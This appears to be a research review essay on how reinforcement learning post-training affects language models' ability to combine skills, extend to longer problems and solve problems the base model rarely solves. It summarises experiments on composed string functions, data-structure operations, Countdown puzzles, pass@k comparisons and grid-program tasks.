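GSM8K problems are familiar to most language models. To avoid this, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that alter a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts marks around each character, so func_15(func_16("aab")) gives "«a»«b»". Problems get harder as more functions are nested, so difficulty can be measured by counting them.

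They first taught the functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on correct worked answers. The prompts left out the definitions, so the model had to recall what each function did from its name. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on single functions, pairs, or a mixture of the two, rewarding only the correct final string. The test compositions used functions that the model had learned in fine-tuning but that had not appeared in reinforcement learning.

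After training on single functions, the model was right about 90% of the time on single functions, under 25% on pairs and almost never on three or more. If its errors on each function had been independent, it would have scored 81% on pairs and 73% on triples. The model trained on pairs reached 64% on pairs, 27% on triples and about 15% on four functions. So what it learned extended to longer combinations than it was trained on, though each added function cut its accuracy roughly in half.

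Yuan and colleagues also trained a version on the pairs by repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own correct answers. It reached only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on triples. Practising on composite problems was therefore not enough by itself, and the training method mattered too.

Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify responses to three-function problems, and the failures help to explain the gap. When the model trained on single functions failed, it ignored the nesting more than half the time and misread it over a third of the time. After training on pairs, no response ignored the nesting, and the most common failure, at 55%, was an error in applying one of the functions.

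Part of this may be an artefact of the training setup. Both earlier stages, the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning on single functions, used only prompts with one function, which could teach the model to treat every prompt that way. Some of the improvement from training on pairs would then come from undoing that tendency rather than from learning a new skill.

Yuan and colleagues' pass@k results are some evidence that reinforcement learning did more than sharpen existing abilities. On problems with five functions, the model trained on the mixture led the fine-tuned model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. On single functions and pairs, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as expected from sharpening. The lead on five functions could still have widened because training raised very small probabilities of success, but at over 1,000 attempts per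 problem, even that would be a real change in what the model can do in practice.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a better check on the bad-habit explanation. It used the same base model and 24 of the same functions, but its fine-tuning traces already combined three functions. It also added ten routing rules, which determine what each function receives. For instance, the third function might take only the first result, or the first and second results joined together.

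In one experiment, copies of the same fine-tuned model received 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or compositions of three functions, and were then tested on new compositions of four.

| Training after fine-tuning | Accuracy on four functions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | |
| RL on single functions | 14.8% | 10.0 points |
| RL on three-function compositions | 42.6% | 37.8 points |

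The model had seen nested functions from the start, so unfamiliarity with nesting can't explain the 28-point difference. The amount of practice might explain some of it, because each attempt at a composition applies three functions, while each attempt at a single-function problem applies only one. A run with three times as many single-function attempts would be a fairer comparison.

The results of another experiment are harder to explain by the amount of practice. Kong and colleagues removed eight functions from reinforcement learning, then put them back either as single-function problems or inside compositions. The single-function problems recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the gains did not carry over well to deeper compositions. The compositions recovered much more. Compositions also helped when the researchers removed a routing rule. Short ones that used the rule largely restored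 performance, and did so better than longer ones.

In a wider test on compositions of two to eight functions, the model trained with reinforcement learning on three-function compositions scored about 40 points higher on average than the model trained with fine-tuning alone. It also scored 44 points higher on single functions, which it had never practised separately in either stage.

Practising single functions barely improved results on longer problems in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but it tripled a low score in Kong and colleagues'. The most likely reason is that Kong and colleagues' model had already seen how to join functions, so becoming more reliable at each one could help it solve longer problems. However, the two studies tested different depths, and neither isolated the effect of that earlier exposure.

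### Why practice on composites helps with single steps, but not the reverse

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested transfer in both directions between single-operation and composite problems on data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. In a single-operation problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composite version, it must then delete the item at position 0, insert 5 at position 1, and report only the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3].

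Copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on either single operations or composites for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. For composites, length means both the starting size of the structure and the number of operations. The response limit rose from 4,096 tokens for the shortest problems to 16,384 for the longest.

He and colleagues drew each problem as a dependency graph, which shows which steps need the results of which others, and compared three kinds:

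- **Chains of one operation**, such as a series of insertions. Training on single insertions gave only marginal gains here.
- **Chains of mixed operations**, with insertions and deletions in random order. Training on single operations gave little or no gain over the base model, however many switches between operations a problem had.
- **Graphs that branch and merge.** To build a segment tree, the model splits a list in half, summarises each half separately and then combines the summaries, so it has to go back for a result it worked out much earlier. All the models were nearly perfect at the separate operations, but the one trained only on those soon fell to almost zero on whole trees.

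Training on composites raised accuracy on all three, though this model's accuracy also fell sharply on larger segment trees. On single operations, it did about as well as the model trained only on those. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same asymmetry on mixed chains. In a small trial with software tools, training on 300 requests that needed one call did not carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on 300 multi-call requests worked for both.

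The theory in the paper gives two reasons for the asymmetry. Errors compound, as in the arithmetic above, and a long problem leads the model into situations that single-operation practice rarely covers. He and colleagues call this coverage shift. Let a context *c* be an operation together with its input, and let *q*(*c*) be its share of the single-operation practice. Let μₜ(*c*) be the chance that a solution with no mistakes so far meets that context at step *t*. If ε is the model's average error rate on the practice problems, then for a task of *T* steps

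$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\;\le\; C_T\,\varepsilon,\qquad C_T=\max_c\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}.$$

The proof uses the fact that a wrong final answer requires a first mistake at some step, so the chance of failure is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step. Those chances depend on how often each context comes up in long problems, whereas ε depends on how often it comes up during practice. *C*_T is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second.

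If practice matches the long problems exactly, *C*_T equals *T*. A 1% error rate on practice examples then limits the failure rate on 30-step tasks to 30%, close to the 26% expected if errors are independent. But suppose some context comes up once in every long problem and makes up only one in 1,000 practice examples. *C*_T is then at least 1,000 and the bound is above 100%, so the 1% error rate no longer guarantees anything about long problems. Branching problems can be worse still, because the model has to choose between operations when several are ready at once, and problems with one operation never involve that choice.

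Single-step accuracy can badly mislead about performance on the full task, as an extreme case from the proofs shows. Suppose a model has to insert the numbers 1 to 30 into a list in order, and it always gets the last insertion wrong and the others right. It scores 97% when tested on the 30 insertions separately, but it fails every full task. If it made errors at the same average rate but independently, it would succeed 36% of the time.

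Transfer in the other direction has no such multiplier. If a wrong first step always ruins the final answer, a model that solves 90% of composite problems gets at most 10% of first steps wrong. This bound covers only the contexts that come up at the start of a composite problem, but it holds however long the problem is.

This is a reason not to rely on single-step practice, but it doesn't prove that such practice must fail, because the actual failure rate may be far below the bound. The assumption that a wrong first step is fatal also rules out noticing and repairing mistakes, which is central to the extrapolation hypothesis. He and colleagues deliberately left out models with heavy reasoning training, so their experiments provide little evidence about models that routinely check their work.

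### More steps, or a new arrangement of steps?

A problem can be harder than the training problems because it needs more steps or because it needs familiar steps in a new arrangement. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses "length generalisation" for success on larger problems and "compositional generalisation" for success on new combinations at a size the model has already practised. Giving a model a problem with thirty insertions after training it on problems with ten tests only length generalisation. Yuan and colleagues' three-function problems test both, because they are deeper than the training problems and use functions that the model had never combined during reinforcement learning.

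Park and colleagues separated the two in Countdown. They replaced the numbers in each solution with letters and merged equivalent forms, so that (A + B) + C and C + (A + B) count as one pattern. Puzzles with three or four numbers have 114 patterns. The usual way of generating puzzles favours addition, and 18 patterns never appeared in a sample of 10,000 puzzles from an existing collection. Park and colleagues therefore built a training set with nearly equal numbers of each pattern and trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on it.

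The length tests used five and six numbers, with up to 2,048 and 4,096 tokens instead of the 1,024 used in training. The figures are average accuracy over 32 attempts. The 7B column uses the checkpoint from just before its training reward began to fall.

| Numbers in the puzzle | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (practised) | 82% | 81% | 86% |
| 5 | 36% | 39% | 46% |
| 6 | 10% | 18% | 17% |

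The base models scored close to zero on five and six numbers at the same limits, so the gains came from training. The trained models solved about 70% of the five-number puzzles and over 40% of the six-number ones at least once in 32 attempts, so they could often solve larger puzzles, but not reliably.

To test new combinations, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern that contains it or reduces to it. The 1.5B model learned to use these patterns anyway, starting with A/B + C. The base model could already write expressions of this shape but almost never did so for the puzzles that needed them, so training taught it when to use the pattern.

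The structure of a solution affected how soon and how well the models learned it. They first learned balanced patterns, such as (A + B) × (C − D), where each half is a small calculation. They learned lopsided patterns later, and Park and colleagues found that they had the most trouble when the complicated part comes last. For example, the only way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model writing this from left to right has to commit to "8 ÷" before it reaches the bracket that makes the division work. The table gives the share of the models' answers that were correct for four-number patterns with division as the final operation.

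| Numbers on each side of the division | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three, then one | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One, then three | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The advantage of balanced patterns holds at every model size and also for subtraction. The evidence that a late complication is worse than an early one comes mainly from the smallest model. With subtraction, the 7B model did slightly better when the complicated part came last (86% against 84%), and each figure is based on two or three training runs. Balanced patterns also have at most two operations in sequence instead of three, and this shorter sequence may partly explain their advantage.

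Formal proofs show some sign of the same preference. Park and colleagues compared proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a theorem-proving model, with the data its developers had used to fine-tune it before reinforcement learning. On the same problems, 35% of proofs in the fine-tuning data ended with the harder part, compared with 29% of the model's proofs, while the share of balanced proofs rose from 51% to 56%. The model from just before reinforcement learning isn't public, so the comparison relies on the fine-tuning data, which may not closely match how that model behaved.

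Kong and colleagues found that their model did worse on new combinations of functions than on practised ones, even when the number of steps was the same. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on compositions of two and three functions, it solved 98% of three-function problems whose combination it had practised and 55% of those with a new combination. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by 33 points on the new combinations, from 22%, and by 15 points on the practised ones, from 83%.

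Training may help little on a new task that requires an operation the model has never learned. He et al. took a model trained to build search trees and tested it on trees that sort points in two dimensions, which require an extra operation for splitting the points. The original training improved its performance on the new task only a little, far less than training directly on that task did.

### How composite do the easy problems have to be?

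These results suggest that training on easy problems is most likely to help with hard ones when the easy problems already require a model to combine skills. The experiments in *e3* meet this condition, since even their smallest Countdown puzzles need two operations and an easy mathematics problem usually takes several steps. Their success is therefore consistent with the failure of single-skill training elsewhere.

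Practising problems with several steps is not enough, however. GSM8K problems typically need a few steps of arithmetic each, but practising them one at a time barely improved performance on Motwani and colleagues' chained problems, because the model had not practised carrying an answer from one problem into the next. Whether a training problem counts as a single skill or a composite therefore depends on the harder problem the model is meant to solve, and for natural problems nobody has a list of the connections that matter.

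The model must also be able to solve the composite problems some of the time. When Motwani and colleagues trained on five-problem chains from the start, accuracy on those chains ended at 1.5%, below the untrained model's 3.6%. If chains of the same length were equally hard, a 3.6% success rate would mean that only a quarter of 8-rollout groups contained a correct answer. For pairs, at 35%, 97% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers, giving the model plenty to learn from.

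Joining existing problems takes little work, so a developer could make composites for almost any subject with checkable answers. Training on Motwani and colleagues' chains of school-level problems raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. The gap between the two methods is about one problem out of 30, and on AIME 2025 they were almost level, at 3.0% and 2.7%. *R-Horizon* (2025) reports larger effects for R1-Qwen-7B, a model that already wrote long reasoning traces. Training on pairs of mathematics problems instead of single ones raised its score by 17.4 points on pairs of AIME 2024 problems and by 7.5 points on the ordinary AIME 2024 problems.

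It is less clear how far a habit of combining skills carries over to different kinds of problem. Yuan and colleagues found encouraging transfer from string problems to Countdown. They taught Llama the basics of both tasks, then ran reinforcement learning on strings alone. The model solved 17% of three-number Countdown puzzles without reinforcement learning, 20% after practising single string functions and 35% after practising both single functions and pairs. With four numbers, only the model that had practised pairs scored much above zero, at just 6%.

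The result is weaker on more realistic tasks. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) examines models inside a harness, the software that manages how a model works through a long task. Reinforcement learning on short tasks raised the average score on long tasks with a different structure by 7 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, but by only 2.4 for the stronger Qwen3.8-27B. Training on purpose-built synthetic tasks raised the averages by 2.7 and 4.4 points more, respectively.

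The string and data-structure tasks also don't require search, which is much of what the extrapolation hypothesis is about. Each problem specifies the next operation or a fixed procedure for finding it, so the model only has to carry out a plan. Countdown does require search, but Park and colleagues classify only the final expressions, not the attempts that led to them. So none of the four main studies directly tests whether practising one cycle of proposing and checking is enough to make a model good at long chains of such cycles.

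A model may need little practice at combining skills if it already has each skill separately. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a model fine-tuned on the separate skills first could learn to combine them with less than 10% of the composite data, so the abilities a model has before reinforcement learning are important.

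## What must a model already be able to do before reinforcement learning starts?

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward can only reinforce solutions that a model already produces occasionally. Some researchers conclude that it adds no new abilities and only makes existing ones more reliable. Others think it can combine existing abilities into new ones, and the extrapolation hypothesis is closer to this view.

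### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually passed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts per problem.

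They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

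Yue and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy rose throughout reinforcement learning, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) slowly fell. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. They conclude that the base model sets the limit for this kind of training. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@*k* at every *k* they tested.

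Guessing could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. They found at least one sound solution for five of six such problems with the base model and four of six with the trained one. Lucky guesses therefore account for a minority of these successes.

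*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes the gains from reinforcement learning to changes in the final output probabilities and finds that the internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same.

### Does longer and broader training change this?

In their 2025 essay, Setlur and Kumar accept that reinforcement learning often only sharpens what the base model already does, but they say this happens when training limits responses to under about 8,000 tokens, uses a narrow set of problems such as AIME alone, and rewards only outcomes. When responses must be short, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat solutions that have already worked. Those solutions are then sampled and reinforced more often, and responses become shorter and less varied. Setlur and Kumar argue that training can avoid this by teaching the model to chain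 basic skills into reasoning traces that the base model would rarely write.

Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH experiment roughly meets all three conditions, with 2,000 problems, an outcome reward and a cap of 8,192 tokens. But *e3* also used outcome rewards, so if Setlur and Kumar are right about their own model, an outcome reward isn't enough to prevent discovery. Their evidence from *e3*, however, only goes up to pass@32, where sharpening can still produce a lead.

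In May 2025, NVIDIA researchers released ProRL, which tested longer training on a broader range of tasks. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using GRPO with a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and periodically reset that copy so that training could continue. They argued that sharpening is typical in subjects the base model already knows well, and that reinforcement learning can add much more in other subjects.

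Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, a group that includes four of ProRL's developers, checked this question by question. They gave the base model and ProRL the same number of attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 depending on the task. For the second version of ProRL, the results were:

| | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only ProRL solved it | 9 | 39 |
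| Only the base model solved it | 62 | 113 |
| Neither solved it | 127 | 666 |

Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that rarely solves a problem can fail every one of thousands of attempts at it. But chance alone would not make losses outnumber gains by more than three to one. Most of the gains came outside mathematics, as ProRL would predict, but so did most of the losses.

The first version of ProRL still outperformed its base model on three puzzle tasks at the largest number of attempts tested. On other tasks, it was much more accurate with a single attempt but solved no more problems than the base model when both had many attempts. On one set of hard graph-colouring problems, for example, ProRL scored 96% with a single attempt and the base model scored 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

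*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows and then widens the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite order on AIME 2025 and Minerva, where the number of solvable problems rose partway through training but ended below where it started.

### What pass@k can't show

A model's average pass@256 can fall even while it learns to solve new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably close to 100% already. Further training on the problem can't raise that figure much, but it can make the model's attempts less varied and so leave it unable to solve other problems. When they tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B through training, the model became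 able early on to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

When the model was trained only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout fails, but this method scores a wrong answer −1, so training can still move the model away from its failed attempts. The result suggests that the usual decline in pass@k comes partly from the choice of training problems.

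Whether training appears to sharpen an existing ability or create a new one can also depend on how many steps a composite problem has. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on each step from 30% to 90%, and errors are independent. On a four-step problem, its success rate rises from 0.8% to 66%. Both the base and trained models almost always succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the change looks like sharpening. On a 12-step problem, the success rate rises from about one in 1.9 million to 28%. The base model has a 0.05% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the same improvement looks like a new ability.

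Pass@k also cannot distinguish sharpening from the kind of search that Setlur and colleagues want to encourage. In the earlier example, ten checked guesses in one trace raise pass@1 from 10% to 65%. The base model has the same chance of success over ten separate attempts, and at large *k* both curves approach 100%. The pass@k graph would look like sharpening even though the model had learned to search. The model would also have gained a useful ability, because it can now pick out the right answer itself, whereas pass@k counts a success whenever any attempt matches the answer key.

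So if the base model catches up at large *k*, that counts against the claim that training made new problems solvable, but it does not rule out the weaker claim of budget extrapolation. To test the stronger claim well, researchers need tasks where they know which skills, and which combinations of them, the model has practised.

### Teaching the separate skills first

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* uses invented people so that the model can't have learned the facts in pretraining. The questions require combining facts the model has memorised with facts given in the prompt. For example, one question is what the business partner of Global View's new chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall who the partner is.

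Qwen2.5-1.5B first learned the two skills separately, by fine-tuning on about 88,000 questions that needed only memorised facts and 2,700 that needed only facts in the prompt. GRPO then trained it with an outcome reward on 12,800 mixed questions that needed both. The tests used chains of relations from the mixed training set, new chains of familiar relations, and chains with a relation that appeared in no training question. The table gives accuracy on mixed questions, with other training methods for comparison.

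| Training | Familiar chains | New chains | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| The same skills, with RL on some of the questions | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the separate skills, then RL on mixed questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the full set of mixed questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuning on separate and mixed questions together | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |

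In models that had already learned both skills, reinforcement learning on mixed questions doubled accuracy, even on relations that no question had used. Models that had learned only one skill did not generalise well after the same training. Over three runs, models that began with the separate skills averaged 48.8% on new relations after reinforcement learning, compared with 31.5% for models that began with mixed questions. The two groups scored about the same on new chains of familiar relations.

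Pass@k also differed between these two starting points. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept its lead at 512 attempts when fine-tuning had covered the separate skills, but lost it by 32 attempts when fine-tuning had covered mixed questions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast in mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised only pass@1 in a model that had already been trained on solutions to the same questions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint.

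Learning separate skills first also helped on longer chains. On five-relation questions that included a new relation, the model trained first on separate skills scored 30.4%, and the model trained first on mixed questions scored 15.2%. The paper describes this as extrapolation, but about 5% of the training questions had five relations, so the model had a little training at that length.

Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model already answered between 24% and 35% of mixed questions correctly, which gave reinforcement learning plenty of successes to work with. The paper's larger claim, that reinforcement learning created a mechanism the model lacked, therefore goes too far. The "atomic" skills also involved several steps, since each question about memorised facts or about the prompt required a chain of two to five relations. The model had therefore practised chaining and only had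 to learn to switch between sources. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the failure of single-step practice in other studies.

### When the model has never solved a composite problem

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, chose a task that their base model could not do at all. The model sees three pairs of grids and must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The program must also work on 22 further pairs. Programs can use 119 operations, such as rotating or recolouring a grid, and a program's depth is the number of layers of nested operations.

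Fine-tuning on examples that only look composite can teach a model almost nothing about composition. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which takes one operation. Ma and Anand fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 450 depth-1 examples and 100 depth-2 examples. Pass@64 on new depth-2 tasks averaged 18.3% when the depth-2 training programs had no such shortcut and the grids shown ruled out simpler explanations. It was at most 0.6% when the training programs could be replaced by simpler ones.

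They then tried reinforcement learning on models that had seen only depth-1 examples. In four runs, depth-2 pass@64 never exceeded 1%. Three of those runs failed for ordinary tuning reasons, such as a learning rate that was too low, so the runs alone are weak evidence. Sampling gives better evidence. A model fine-tuned only on depth-1 examples wrote 512 programs for each of 500 depth-2 tasks, and none of the 256,000 programs was correct, so an outcome reward would have had nothing to reinforce.

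When GRPO started from a model that had seen 100 depth-2 examples, it raised depth-2 pass@64 by 2.1 points, but the gain disappeared by 512 attempts. When it started from a model that had seen 250, it produced no detectable gain. A further run that trained only on depth-2 tasks clearly sharpened the model, raising pass@1 from 2% to 11% while lowering pass@64 from 24% to 18%.

Training one level deeper also failed. When Ma and Anand trained the 100-example model only on depth-3 tasks, at most one in 2,048 rollouts succeeded, and pass@64 rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. Adding 250 depth-3 examples to the fine-tuning data instead raised pass@64 to 9.2%.

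### Why do these results differ?

Yuan et al. and Kong et al. both found that reinforcement learning on small compositions of string functions helped with deeper ones. Their problems specify which functions to apply and how to connect them, so a model that learns to follow the instructions can use the same procedure at any depth. In the grid task, the model has to work out which operations to use, and a rule for carrying out nested operations doesn't help much with that. There are 587 possible depth-1 programs, while Ma and Anand's sample of depth-2 programs alone contained 33,000.

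Pretraining may also matter. Ma and Anand suggest that positive results come from areas where pretraining has already exposed the model to the relevant skills. A language model has learned what an adviser or a spouse is before it is trained on any invented biographies, but Qwen3-8B had no ability in the grid language before fine-tuning.

The studies also differ in how often the model succeeded before reinforcement learning. In the biography study, roughly a quarter to a third of attempts at mixed questions were correct. In the grid study, fewer than 2% of attempts at depth 2 were correct, even after 100 examples. Ma and Anand used groups of 64 rollouts, so a pass@64 of about 20% means that around four in five depth-2 groups contained no success. At depth 3, about 99 in 100 groups contained none. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a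 consensus consistent with this pattern, that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's behaviour where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

Rare success explains the failure at depth 3 better than it explains the weak results at depth 2, where a fifth of groups provided a signal. Ma and Anand also tried giving partial credit to programs that contained a correct intermediate step. The share of attempts that earned this credit rose from 18% to 36%, but the number of tasks solved did not detectably increase.

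Another possible reason is that the model answered in about 20 tokens, without reasoning first. The grid task seems well suited to proposing and checking, because a model could test a candidate program on the three pairs it is given. A model that writes only the final program has no tokens in which to do this. Ma and Anand did test two formats with written reasoning, and both lowered accuracy after fine-tuning. But the reasoning in those formats only explained an already correct program, with no failed attempts or revisions. The study is therefore strong evidence about reinforcement learning on direct answers, but much weaker evidence about models that search in long traces. Repeating it with a model that already checks and revises its programs would better test the extrapolation hypothesis.

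### Supplying the missing ability

If a model never solves a kind of problem, a developer can show it some solutions before reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked only 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO on a wider set. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

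Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, tried to supply the missing ability without asking the model to imitate anyone. ExpRL is a form of mid-training, a stage that prepares a model for its main reinforcement learning. It uses problems with written solutions, but the model being trained never sees those solutions. A second copy of the model acts as a judge, comparing each attempt with the solution and giving it a score from 1 to 5, which becomes a reward between 0 and 1:

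$$s=\frac{\text{score}-1}{4}.$$

Suppose four attempts all reach the wrong answer, but two make progress and score 3 while the others score 1. The rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the better attempts have an advantage of +0.25 and the worse ones −0.25. An outcome reward would have given all four 0. A second version of ExpRL scores the attempt after each section and rewards that section by how much it raises the score.

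The approach relies on checking being easier than solving, and having a written solution makes checking much easier. On mathematics problems, the judge's average error rate was 17.8% with the right solution, 39.2% with no solution and 50.4% with the solution to a different problem.

Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed in all 64 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. They then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The table gives pass@1 after both stages.

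| First stage | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, neither stage | 46.5% | 51.4% | 40.6% | 31.4% |
| Imitating the written solutions | 26.6% | 30.3% | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| RL with an outcome reward | 56.0% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 35.3% |
| ExpRL, scoring whole attempts | 59.1% | 61.7% | 49.1% | 37.9% |
| ExpRL, scoring each section | 58.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 35.7% |

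Both versions beat the alternatives shown on every benchmark, though some of the leads are small. Training the model to imitate human-written solutions did lasting damage, probably because they were so unlike its own reasoning. Its AIME 2026 score fell from 51% to 6% immediately after that stage.

It is less clear that ExpRL enabled the model to solve new problems. Its first stage raised pass@1 on AIME 2026 by about 6 points but pass@16 by less than 1, which looks more like sharpening. Pass@16 rose more on HMMT, by 1.4 to 3.0 points. On the training problems, which give more direct evidence, the version of ExpRL that scored each section made previously unsolved problems solvable faster than outcome rewards did. Xiang and colleagues also found more checking, self-correction and backtracking in the trained model than in the base model.

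Partial credit helped Qwen3-4B-Instruct but not the model in Ma and Anand's grid task. Qwen3-4B-Instruct already wrote out its reasoning and solved nearly half of the AIME 2025 problems, so an attempt that earned partial credit may often have needed only a few additional steps of a familiar kind. In the grid task, the model could earn more credit for correct intermediate steps without finding the operation that completed the program.

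ExpRL needs a reliable written solution for every problem, and even with those solutions it isn't always the better choice. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B that mixed mathematics, science and programming, ExpRL raised the score on programming problems from 36.5% to 41.9%, while reinforcement learning that ran the code and rewarded correct results reached 55.0%.

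## Do easy problems in the training mix help a model learn problems it never solves?

Training on easy problems doesn't require written solutions, as ExpRL does, and most training sets already contain many easy problems. If practising them led to even a few successes on hard problems, GRPO could build on those. Qu and colleagues tested this by adding easy problems to a set of hard ones, but the model was less accurate on the hard problems than when it trained only on the hard set.

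### Adding easy problems to a hard training set

The hard set contained 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts at each. Qu and colleagues used GRPO to train copies of the model on these problems alone, with 256 easy problems added, or with about 1,000 easy problems added. The base model solved the easy problems in roughly 30% of attempts. Every run limited responses to 16,384 tokens during training, and the scores below come from tests with twice that limit.

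| Training set | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 77.3% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 81.4% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 82.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 83.8% | 37.0% | 60.1% |

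Training on the hard problems alone could work because the base model already solved them 0.57% of the time. At that rate, roughly one in 22 groups of 8 rollouts contains a success for the model to learn from.

Easy problems helped at first. In the training curves, the share of hard problems solved within 32 attempts rose faster with 256 easy problems in the mix than without them. The model trained on the mix then levelled off, while the model trained only on hard problems kept improving and overtook it. When the mix used still easier problems, which the base model solved about 60% of the time, even more of the hard set remained unsolved.

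### Why the contest scores rose

As the hard-set score fell from 13.6% to 8.2% to 2.2%, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 49.6% to 57.2% to 61.9%. The two scores can move in opposite directions because AIME 2025 isn't hard for this model. The base model already succeeded on 48% of its attempts there, and Qu and colleagues note that the contest overlaps in difficulty with their easy problems. Training on such problems mostly made the model more reliable. Between the hard-only run and the run with 1,000 easy problems, pass@1 on AIME rose by 12 points, but pass@16 rose by only 2.4, which is less than one problem out of 30.

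HMMT is harder, and its results are more mixed. Adding easy problems raised pass@1 by about 6 points but lowered pass@16 slightly.

The hard set also consists of training problems, so 13.6% is the model's accuracy on problems it had practised repeatedly, whereas AIME and HMMT test it on new ones. Some of the improvement in the hard-set score may be specific to those 256 problems. Training on them alone raised that score by 13 points, and raised AIME by only 1.5 and HMMT by 2. But pass@16 on HMMT rose by almost 11 points, so the model learned something it could use on new problems.

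The easy problems were clearly worth including for a developer who wants better contest scores. But the claim that easy problems help training make progress on hard ones should be judged by the hard-set scores, which count against it.

### How one problem can hold back another

Qu and colleagues attribute the result to ray interference, a term from a 2019 paper by Tom Schaul and colleagues on plateaus in deep reinforcement learning. In ray interference, on-policy training tends to keep improving a model on problems where it already earns reward, which can slow or reverse its progress on the others.

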